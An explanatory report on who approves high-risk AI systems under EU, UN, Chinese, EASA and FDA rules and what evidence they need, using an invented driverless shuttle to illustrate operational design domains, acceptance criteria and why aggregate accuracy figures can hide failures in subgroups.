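# Evidence required to approve high-risk AI systems for operational use

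## Who approves high-risk AI systems and on what legal basis

High-risk AI systems are those whose errors can injure people or deprive them of something important, such as a job, a benefit or their liberty. Examples include software that detects pedestrians for a driverless vehicle and software that ranks applications for public support. Before such a system goes into use, its maker usually has to assemble evidence that it is safe enough, and someone has to judge that evidence. That judge may be a public authority, a private organisation with a public mandate or, often in the European Union, the maker itself.

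The approver decides whether a specific version of a system may be used for a specific purpose in specific conditions. The version matters because engineers can change how a system behaves without changing its name. In vehicle safety systems, retraining produces a new version, which the maker must validate and have assessed again, according to a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. The purpose matters because overlooking a pedestrian can be trivial in software that counts them for a traffic survey but fatal in software that tells a vehicle when to brake. The conditions matter because a system that works at noon may fail at dusk. Engineers call the full set of conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain.

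In this report, "applicant" means whoever must produce the evidence, although individual laws use the terms "provider", "manufacturer" or "sponsor". "Assessing body" means any organisation that examines the evidence before the system is used.

### Models, errors and standards

Suppose a company wants to run a small driverless shuttle on public roads. The shuttle relies on a pedestrian detector, a program that marks the people in camera images. To build it, the company's engineers collected images in which workers had already marked the pedestrians, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. An algorithm then adjusted the program's internal numbers until its marks largely agreed with the workers'. The result is a trained model, and the images are its training data.

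A model can fit the peculiarities of its training images and then fail on new ones, so good results on the training data are weak evidence that it works. Engineers therefore run the finished model on separate images, called the test data. The detector can miss a pedestrian who is present, or raise a false alarm by reporting a shadow or a poster as a pedestrian. A miss can kill someone, while a false alarm makes the shuttle brake unnecessarily, which is mostly a nuisance but can make a standing passenger fall. Engineers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, so an assessing body needs to see the figures for both.

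Machine-learning engineers and regulators use the word "validation" differently. Engineers often use it for the stage of development in which they compare and tune candidate models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, defines it in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) as confirming with objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. An excellent "validation score" from tuning does not meet that definition. The FDA asks applicants to avoid the engineers' sense of the word in their submissions.

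A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission then publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. A maker that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a number, so a maker that ignores the standards has to make its own case that its level is appropriate.

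### Self-assessment and notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in every EU member state, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 43 governs conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the legal requirements. Depending on the system, the provider carries out this procedure alone or with a notified body. A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing or certification company, that a member state has designated for third-party assessment.

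Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits and credit scoring), law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. In every area except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and may then put the system on the market without an outside organisation reviewing the evidence. For example, a company that sells a city an AI system for ranking benefit claims assesses that system itself, and authorities may examine the file only later, perhaps after a complaint.

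The biometric area covers remote identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), categorisation and emotion recognition. A provider may assess such a system alone only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt where standards are lacking. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

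Annex I covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Such AI is high-risk if the product law requires third-party assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. For products in Section A of the annex, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and the provider shows compliance through the product law's procedure. For products in Section B, such as motor vehicles, aircraft and railways, the Act's own conformity assessment does not apply. The sector's authorities remain in charge, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for that sector. The invented shuttle falls under Section B, so its maker needs a vehicle approval, and no notified body under the AI Act will assess the pedestrian detector.

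### The new timetable

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the AI Act before its main duties began to apply. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Providers of stand-alone systems in Annex III must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products under Annex I, the date moved back a year to 2 August 2028.

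European Union legislators wrote in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, that standards, common specifications, guidance, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were all late. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason and put the working of the rules at risk. The standards were indeed late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), a notice from Denmark's standards organisation dated 10 July, listed the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still in public consultation. Consultation on the drafts on bias and data quality was not due to start until September. The draft on computer vision, the field that includes pedestrian detection, awaited a new vote after comments. Only the standard on quality management had passed its formal vote.

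One objection to the delay is that it gives providers more time while other people bear the risk. Someone who applies for a job or a benefit in early 2027 may face a system whose provider has had no duty under the Act to show how accurate it is. The Act's grace period makes this worse. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. Under the recitals to the 2026 amendments, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A later date therefore lets more designs qualify for the exemption. The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave an old design alone, since a significant improvement would trigger the full assessment. The exception is systems for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

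Another objection is that the new dates, like the old ones, are fixed regardless of whether the standards are ready. If the standards are delayed again, providers will be in roughly the same position in December 2027 as they were in the summer of 2026.

The argument from missing standards is especially strong for self-assessment, because a provider that judges its own system against the word "appropriate", with no standard to define it, can declare almost anything sufficient. The argument is much weaker as a justification for the grace period. Late standards may explain why a design sold in November 2027 needed no assessment that month, but they hardly explain why the same design should still need none in 2035.

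### Third-party assessment after the 2026 amendments

The amendments also settled a dispute about AI in products. Under the revised Article 43(3), a manufacturer does not have to choose third-party assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component. If the product law offers a choice of procedures, the manufacturer keeps that choice. The dispute arose because Article 6 classes AI in a product as high-risk only where the product law calls for third-party assessment, yet some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid it by applying harmonised standards. Before the amendments, the Act could have been read as removing that option and requiring the manufacturer to use a notified body.

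A manufacturer may forgo third-party assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in the Act's section on high-risk systems: risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The standard closest to publication in July 2026 concerned quality management, a duty in a different section of the Act. As a result, few manufacturers can yet use the route that the revised article allows. The route will become important once the standards are complete, because some safety-related AI will then reach the market without outside examination of the evidence.

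Where a product law requires a notified body, as it does for many medical devices, that body examines the AI requirements and the quality management system along with the product's other requirements. Bodies already designated under a product law may do this under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new Annex XIV classifies their competence using one set of codes for the product laws, another for the three kinds of biometric system, and a third for the underlying technology. The technology codes have separate entries for image and video processing, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body with expertise in medical devices therefore cannot assume that it may assess every kind of AI in them.

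European Union legislators also narrowed the high-risk category. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product no longer makes its AI high-risk if it needs third-party assessment only because of radio interference that does not affect health or safety. The legislators moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where providers of Section A products may skip parts of the AI Act because their own sector's law protects people at least as well. Applicants in these sectors cannot yet know exactly which requirements their files must meet.

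The amendments also give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, a role before market entry. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system is high-risk and needs third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays. For systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, this role is limited to biometric systems, because the law leaves out AI related to Annex I products and only biometric systems within Annex III can need a notified body. A company that sells a hiring tool built on its own general-purpose model will come under the Office's supervision but will still assess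 the tool itself.

### Vehicles

Road vehicles in the EU need type approval. The manufacturer presents a vehicle type to a national approval authority, and the authority or a technical service working for it examines documents and carries out tests. Once the type is approved, the manufacturer may produce vehicles that match it. The Commission set a procedure for fully automated vehicles in 2022, in the binding Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. The approval covers the automated driving system as a whole, so the evidence on the invented shuttle's pedestrian detector would be one part of a larger file. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car model before sale.

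New international rules on automated driving are close but not yet in force. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a framework for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that manufacturers will have to run audited safety management systems, show that their test environments are credible, and demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month later, but the regulation on type approval, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft on 30 July, according to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026). It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months. It therefore cannot take effect before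 the end of January 2027, and it will not then bind a country that has objected or declared in time that it will not yet apply the regulation.

The 1958 agreement rests on mutual recognition, under which each party accepts approvals granted by other parties. China, Canada and the United States do not belong to it. A parallel Global Technical Regulation exists for them under a separate 1998 agreement. This regulation creates no approval that is valid across countries, and it binds manufacturers only once a country has turned it into national law.

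According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its own mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notice. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with automated driving at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the system must operate without one. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028.

### Aircraft

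The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) assesses new aircraft designs in the EU. The applicant and EASA first settle which requirements apply to the design. The applicant then shows that the design complies with each requirement, and EASA issues a certificate. This process is binding and long established, but it still lacks specific requirements for machine learning.

EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 contains a first set of detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. EASA says they respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and are meant to maintain the current level of safety. A Notice of Proposed Amendment is a consultation document, so applicants do not have to follow it. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular fields of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency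 was still moving toward domain-specific requirements. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components, which leaves it room to adapt them.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA reviews most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they reach the US market, through three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, named after a section of the governing statute, the applicant shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices and requires the most evidence, because the applicant must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

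The evidence required depends on the route to approval. Under 510(k), the applicant compares the device with an older one, which need not contain any AI. The FDA accepts that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a conventional one with the same intended use if, among other conditions, the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This condition can matter a great deal because a trained model may fail on patients or scanners unlike those in its training data. The applicant has to persuade the reviewers that this is a version of a question the older device already raised.

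These routes are set by law, but the FDA's detailed advice on what an AI submission should contain is not. On its status page for the January 2025 draft, the FDA still marks the text as "Not for implementation" and its recommendations as non-binding. Even a final version would not bind the agency or applicants, who could choose another approach that satisfies the statute. Applicants still have good reason to read the draft, because the FDA based it on its experience reviewing AI devices and may ask for more information during any review.

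The FDA has been slow to finalise the draft guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a work plan from the agency's device centre, listed this as a second-tier item. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. In an August discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA (2026) had asked for views on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and monitoring after approval.

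An applicant in December 2026 therefore often has a firm duty to produce evidence while the documents describing what that evidence should look like are still drafts.

| Regime | Systems | Who assesses before use | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III except biometrics | Stand-alone systems, e.g. for hiring or public benefits | The provider | Binding; duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
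| EU AI Act, Annex III biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | The provider if it has fully applied standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body or, for police, immigration and asylum use, a public authority | Binding; duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex I Section A | AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product law prescribes | Binding; duties apply from 2 August 2028 |
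| EU vehicle type approval | Automated vehicles | National approval authority | Binding |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems | National approval authority | Draft; objection period runs to the end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Automated driving systems | Depends on national law | Binds manufacturers only through national law |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles | Chinese vehicle authorities | Mandatory for new types from 1 July 2027 |
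| EASA certification | Aircraft and their equipment | EASA | Binding; the AI specifications are a proposal |
| FDA premarket review | Medical devices | FDA | Binding; the AI guidance is a non-binding draft |

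## Stating where the system will be used and what counts as a pass

The first piece of evidence in an applicant's file is a specification of what the system is for, who will use it and in which conditions, and what thresholds later tests must meet. An assessing body can conclude little from a pedestrian detector's 1% miss rate until it knows whether the test images show the streets, hours and weather in which the vehicle will drive.

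The specification should describe the users, because an untrained operator might act at once on a warning that a trained pilot would check against other instruments. In its non-binding concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to list everyone who will work with the system, with their responsibilities and assumed training.

The stated use can determine whether an application for approval is possible. Aviation engineers grade software by how serious the consequences of an error would be, with A as the most critical level. EASA writes that it will at first accept no AI component trained on labelled examples for use at levels A or B. The same model could therefore be eligible for giving the pilot advice but not for use in a critical flight control.

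### Intended purpose, indications for use and design domains

Regulators use different terms for the stated use, with slightly different scopes. The EU AI Act uses "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because sales material counts, a provider cannot safely state a narrow purpose in its technical file and advertise a broader one.

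The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use (its general purpose) from its indications for use, which describe the disease or condition it will diagnose or treat and the patients it is for. For example, two programs might both help doctors find fractures, but one might be indicated only for adult wrists. Good results on adult wrists would provide little evidence of how well that program works on children.

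In aviation, EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The "operational domain" covers the conditions in which the whole system should work as intended. The "operational design domain" (ODD) describes the conditions for the AI component in finer detail, because a system-level description is usually too coarse to guide the choice of training data.

Road-vehicle law applies the term ODD to the whole driving system. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the ODD's conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. "ODD" may therefore mean different things in an aircraft file and a vehicle file, so a reader should check which level the applicant means.

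### Writing an operational design domain

An ODD is a list of attributes, such as rainfall or road type, with permitted values for each. Annex II of the European Commission's regulation names the conditions that a driving system must recognise: precipitation, time of day, light intensity, fog or mist, road and lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. The manufacturer sets the limits.

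The maker of the invented shuttle wants to carry passengers within a predefined area, which is one of the uses the regulation covers. The shuttle is to run by day and night, in dry weather and in rain. Its ODD might look like this, with every value invented:

| Condition | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | Dry weather; rain up to 5 mm an hour | Heavier rain, snow, hail |
| Time of day | All hours | None |
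| Light | Daylight; darkness under working street lamps | Darkness on unlit streets |
| Fog and mist | Visibility of at least 200 m | Lower visibility |
| Markings | Visible lane edges and crossings | Roadworks that hide them |
| Road category | Two-lane streets with a 30 km/h limit | All other roads |
| Area | One mapped town-centre district | Everywhere else |

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a table format from a road-vehicle standard. Listing a value as included is a claim that the system works at that value in combination with all the other included values. Listing it as excluded means that nobody may operate the system at that value. If an attribute is missing from the table, the developer is assuming that it has no effect and has to validate that assumption. The shuttle's table has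 no row for dirt on the camera lens, so the shuttle's maker would need to add one or show that dirt does not matter.

Some limits depend on one another. The shuttle's maker might allow 5 mm of rain by day but only 2 mm at night, when wet roads reflect headlights. Separate rows for rain and time of day cannot express that rule. EASA's guidance therefore allows one parameter's range to depend on the value of another. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on the wording of the UN driving rules, also recognises dependencies between attributes and between their values.

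Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot handle such conditions and shows only the union of all permitted ranges. For the shuttle, that union would include 5 mm of rain at night, which its maker never meant to claim. The maker would have to state the dependency in a separate rule or apply the 2 mm limit at all hours.

### Tracing conditions down to the AI component

Werner and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, show how a developer can derive the conditions for an AI component from those for a whole aircraft system. Their example is PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots on how to avoid mid-air collisions. It uses two neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice, one for climbing and descending and the other for turning.

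The researchers described how pilots would use PYCASX, then drew up a table of operating conditions for the whole system. The table covers aeroplanes between 10,000 and 66,000 feet that broadcast their positions by radio, and excludes terrain, structures and adverse weather. For each network, the researchers used the table to identify which conditions affected its task. They left out terrain because another system on the aircraft warns of the ground.

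Altitude remained, but as a relative measure, because the network for climbing and descending needs the height difference between two aircraft, whatever their absolute altitude. The table allows each aircraft to climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, and the network covers up to 60 seconds ahead. If one aircraft climbs while the other descends, they can close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time. The network's own table therefore runs from −10,000 to +10,000 feet of relative altitude, and the developers know they need data across that whole range.

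This tracing addresses an EASA objective and lets a reviewer follow a row in the component's table back to an assumption about flying. It can also expose gaps. The researchers compared their 16-attribute table for the turning network with an earlier six-attribute table from MLEAP, an EU-funded project on approving machine learning. MLEAP's table does not specify the type of aircraft, so a developer who followed it could include helicopters in the data for a system meant for aeroplanes.

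The result is still only as reliable as its starting assumptions. The tables for both networks set the pilot's reaction time and the GPS error to zero. The zero reaction time follows earlier research and does little harm in a demonstration. In an approval file it would be a serious defect, because no human pilot reacts instantly and every second of delay leaves less room to manoeuvre.

The tables also leave most data distributions blank, because the final data did not yet exist. EASA wants these distributions because a range shows which values can occur but not how often. Two data sets can cover the same range of climb rates even if one consists almost entirely of level flight.

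### Limits that are too narrow or impossible to detect

An applicant can make testing much easier by narrowing the ODD. A shuttle that ran only on dry days would avoid the hardest images, but it would be of little use in a rainy town. Under the European Commission's regulation, a vehicle that reaches the edge of its ODD must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. A shower during a trip would therefore strand the shuttle's passengers and leave it stationary in the street.

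The regulation lets the manufacturer set the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), so the town buying the service has to judge whether the ODD is wide enough to be useful. Approval also does not guarantee access to the streets, because member states may still regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic and have no duty to designate areas for them.

A limit that the system cannot detect is more dangerous. The regulation requires a driving system to recognise the boundaries of its ODD, respond when a condition no longer holds and anticipate an exit. If the shuttle had only a camera and no way to estimate rainfall, it could not tell when rain exceeded its limit of 5 mm an hour and would drive on into a cloudburst. The maker could add a rain sensor or have a remote operator suspend the service when the weather worsens. It could also test the detector in heavier rain and move the limit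 to a point the vehicle can recognise. Each option would still require evidence that the detection works in time.

PYCASX illustrates both problems. Its table excludes "adverse conditions" without giving a threshold, and its only sensors are GPS and a radio receiver for other aircraft's positions, neither of which measures weather. The pilot would have to apply the exclusion without knowing where it begins. If the exclusion covered every storm, the pilot would lose the system's help whenever the aircraft flew into one.

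### Deriving acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a threshold, fixed before testing, that a result must meet. A company that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that its system passes. Article 9 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose.

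The European Commission's regulation on automated vehicles requires manufacturers to take into account, where available, accident data, data on competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology. These three can lead to different thresholds.

A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative fatality rate based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. These data include crashes involving drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so an automated vehicle could match the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

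The new UN rules adopt a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the rules were final, manufacturers must show that they meet it through a safety case (a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence) rather than through fixed test procedures. But no accident database separates competent and careful drivers from others, so someone has to construct the benchmark.

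The proposed accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves that largely to manufacturers. It asks them to explain how they determine and apply the concept, and does not presume that any one approach is better. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine methods. This flexibility makes sense when national traffic differs, but two manufacturers could meet the same nominal standard using quite different imaginary drivers. The assessing body therefore has to examine each manufacturer's benchmark before its results.

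Braking physics supplies another kind of criterion. If a pedestrian steps into the vehicle's lane, the EU regulation requires the vehicle to avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact exceeds a set value. The values in its table follow from this formula:

time = v / (2b) + r + t / 2

Here v is the closing speed, b the maximum deceleration, r the delay before emergency braking starts and t the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle with standing passengers and a pedestrian ahead, the regulation sets b at 6 m/s², r at 0.1 seconds and t at 0.12 seconds. At 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), the result is 0.69 + 0.10 + 0.06, or about 0.85 seconds. The shuttle must therefore avoid hitting anyone who steps out more than about seven metres ahead, if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

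The regulation applies this requirement regardless of environmental conditions, so the shuttle must meet it even on a rainy night. The shuttle must also react faster than a human driver would. The same regulation assumes that drivers of approaching traffic take 1.5 seconds to react.

In medicine, an existing device often provides the benchmark. An applicant that claims substantial equivalence to an older device can aim for its own device to perform at least as well on the same cases. If the two devices are tested on different patients, the one with the easier cases will look better. The benchmark will also be low if the older device is mediocre.

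Engineers can begin a hazard analysis with a harmful event, such as "the shuttle hits a pedestrian", and work down through everything that could cause it, such as a missed detection or a brake failure. They set a maximum frequency for the event and divide it among the causes. They can also start from each part and work up to what would happen if it failed. The EU regulation requires the approval authority to inspect the analysis in both directions. A common mistake is to multiply the failure rates of two sensors as if they were independent, when heavy rain can weaken both at once.

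The approval authority, rather than the manufacturer, sometimes sets the pass mark. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) gives the authority this task for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The manufacturer still specifies the "smallest relevant object" for the tests, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. Read literally, this definition is circular, because a system that overlooks small children would be tested with a larger object. The authority can counter this by requiring additional scenarios and basing its criteria on the general duty to detect pedestrians.

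### What "unreasonable risk" is compared with

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a fully automated vehicle must be free of unreasonable risk, defined as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable transport services and situations within the ODD. For the shuttle, the benchmark would be the risk posed by something like a minibus with a driver on the same streets, at the same hours and in the same weather.

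This wording prevents a system from looking safe merely because it is compared with driving in riskier conditions. For example, a slow shuttle in a town centre might compare well with national accident figures only because those include fast rural roads. A narrower ODD needs a narrower comparison, but accident data for one district's buses on wet nights may be too sparse to give a reliable rate.

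The word "overall" is a weakness because fewer injuries among passengers could offset more among pedestrians. The regulation partly corrects this by requiring both an overall target and criteria for each safety-relevant scenario. A shuttle that prevented many rear-end collisions but hit more people at crossings than a human driver would should fail the criteria for crossings.

### The shuttle's criterion

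The shuttle maker's main criterion is that the pedestrian detector may miss no more than 2% of the pedestrians marked in the test images in any declared condition. The four conditions are dry days, rainy days, dry nights and rainy nights. Because the limit applies to each condition separately, good results on dry days cannot make up for poor ones on rainy nights. The maker also needs a limit on false alarms.

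The 2% figure is invented to make the reasoning easy to follow. If the shuttle had to brake for 100 pedestrians a day and relied on a single image of each, a 2% miss rate would mean two failures a day. A real shuttle would take many images of each person and probably have other sensors. Its maker would derive the detector's limit from a hazard analysis, and the failure limit for the whole vehicle would be far stricter than 2%.

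## What an overall accuracy figure can and cannot show

Once an applicant has fixed its acceptance criteria, it runs the system on the test data and reports the results. The shortest report is an aggregate accuracy, a single performance figure for all test cases together. This figure is easy to compare and quote, but even a correct one can leave out the information an assessing body most needs.

### The shuttle's test results

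Suppose the maker of the invented shuttle tests its pedestrian detector on 10,000 encounters, each a separate occasion on which a pedestrian was in the camera's view. The detector misses 50 of them, so it finds 99.5%. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Condition | Encounters in the test | Missed | Miss rate | Share of the test | Expected share in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | 90% | 60% |
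| Dry night | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 8% | 25% |
| Rainy night | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |

On rainy nights the detector misses 10% of pedestrians, five times the maker's limit of 2% per condition, but this barely affects the overall figure because rainy nights account for so few of the encounters. If the maker had applied its limit to the total instead, the detector could have missed 170 of the 200 pedestrians on rainy nights and still passed. There could be a similar problem within the daytime row, which combines dry and rainy days even though the maker's criterion treats them separately.

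Real detectors also have trouble in these conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared vehicle detection in clear weather, in fog, in rain and at night, and found that it was least stable at night.

The overall miss rate is an average of the rates in the three rows, weighted by each row's share of the encounters. In the test, those shares depend on when the maker's staff collected images, which may have been mostly during working hours. In service, they depend on the timetable and the weather. If the town mainly wants the shuttle for winter evenings, the last column of the table might apply, and the expected miss rate would be:

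0.60 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.15 × 10% = 0.12% + 0.375% + 1.5% ≈ 2.0%

This is four times the rate in the test, although nobody has changed the detector. Three-quarters of the misses would happen on rainy nights. The calculation also assumes that the rate in each row will be the same on the streets. If the rain on the test nights was only drizzle, 10% may be too low for a wet November.

The 99.5% figure also does not measure false alarms, because every encounter in the test contains a pedestrian. A detector could score 100% even if it also marked every lamp post and litter bin as a person.

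### Groups that nobody labelled

The shuttle's maker can find the weak row because its staff recorded the light and the weather, but often nobody has recorded the attribute that matters. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* and named it hidden stratification. It occurs when a single label such as "fracture" covers several kinds of case and a model does badly on one of them without anyone noticing.

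One example is a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test set by location and appearance. The model found 98.1% of all the fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall. Doctors are also more likely to overlook subtle fractures, so the model was less reliable on the cases where they most needed help.

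Sorting by hand takes experts a lot of time, and they have to think of the right categories. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm instead. They trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and the algorithm divided the images into 15 groups without seeing the correct diagnoses. In most groups the classifier was right about 90% of the time, but in some it was right less than 60% of the time. Splitting the same images by 20 recorded attributes, such as sex, age and other illnesses, revealed no group that weak. In a second experiment, on skin lesions, the algorithm found a group of 738 images on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were false alarms.

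These results need some caution because the algorithm used the classifier's own outputs to form the groups. It may partly have gathered cases on which the classifier was uncertain, where low accuracy is less surprising. The chest X-ray groups also did not match sex, age or ethnicity, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to turn them into a warning doctors could follow. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes a related gap in methods for improving a model's results on its weakest groups, which typically assume that someone has already defined those groups.

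The FDA says in its draft guidance on AI devices that if an applicant evaluates only the total population, acceptable results in some subgroups "may mask lower performance in other subgroups". The device could be unsafe for patients in a subgroup where it performs poorly, and the FDA warns that this may narrow the population for which the device is intended, even if its average performance is good.

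### Errors with different costs

Accuracy counts all errors equally, whatever their consequences. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use this estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a common rule is to choose advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%.

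In a test on 894 women, this rule was right for 710, an accuracy of 79%. It wrongly assigned 164 women with benign tumours to advanced surgery and failed to assign 20 women with malignant tumours to it. The 10% threshold implies that doctors will accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer they treat properly. The 20 missed cancers therefore count as much as 180 unnecessary operations, more than the 164 false alarms.

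Net benefit is a measure that builds in this valuation. It takes the share of patients whom the model correctly flags and subtracts the share whom it wrongly flags, after multiplying the latter by t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold:

net benefit = 414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.44

If doctors gave every woman advanced surgery, the same formula would yield about 0.43. Nearly half of the women had cancer, so this was already a reasonable policy at this threshold. Accuracy makes the gap between the policy and the model look much larger, since treating everyone would be "right" for only 49% of the women, compared with 79% for the model.

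Accuracy can fall even when a model improves. Van Calster and colleagues adjusted the ADNEX model so that its probabilities agreed better with the observed outcomes. At the 10% threshold, the adjusted model detected more of the cancers but raised more false alarms, and its accuracy fell.

### Rare events

High accuracy is easiest to reach when the event a system looks for is rare. Suppose a screening program examines 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. If it flags 90% of the ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the healthy people (its specificity), it flags 90 ill people and 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. Its accuracy is 95%, but a program that never flagged anyone would reach 99%.

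Of the 585 people whom the program flags, only 90 are ill. This share, 15%, is the positive predictive value, and it is what a patient with a positive result wants to know. If p is the prevalence, meaning the share of people who have the illness, then:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If a specialist clinic uses the same program on 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 are ill, it flags 1,800 ill patients and 400 healthy ones. The predictive value rises to 82%, so a positive result is now probably right, whereas before it was probably wrong. Accuracy nevertheless falls from 95% to 94%.

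### The area under the ROC curve

Developers of medical models often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead of accuracy. Many models produce a score, and someone chooses how high it must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when the scores perfectly separate ill patients from healthy ones.

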